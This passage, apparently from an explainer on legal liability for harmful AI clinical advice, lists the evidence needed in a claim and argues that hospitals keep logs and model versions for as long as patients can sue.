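| The version of the model and its instructions, kept in a form that still runs | Whether it would give the same advice again, and what changes if someone adds the illness |
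| The GP's own plan, what he checked and his reason for agreeing | Whether he used his own judgement |
| What he told the patient | Whether she knew about the risk and when to seek help |
| Test results, known limits and staff training from before the system went into use | Whether the practice or hospital chose and introduced it carefully |
| The developer's data, tests, complaints and history of changes | Whether it knew, or should have known, about the fault |
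| Contracts and insurance policies | Who can recover money from whom |
| Blood results and messages after the dose changed | When the harm began and whether anyone could have stopped it |

The version that produced the advice is the easiest of these to lose. A patient in England normally has three years to start a claim, from the injury or from when she learned that it might be somebody's fault, and children have longer. If the woman consults a lawyer after two years, a practice that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, will have no record of what information the system had. The developer may also have replaced the model several times by then.

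A hospital should keep its logs for at least as long as patients can sue, and require the developer by contract to keep every version of the model it has sold. On the day of a serious injury, the hospital should also copy the log and ask the developer to preserve the model before the next update.
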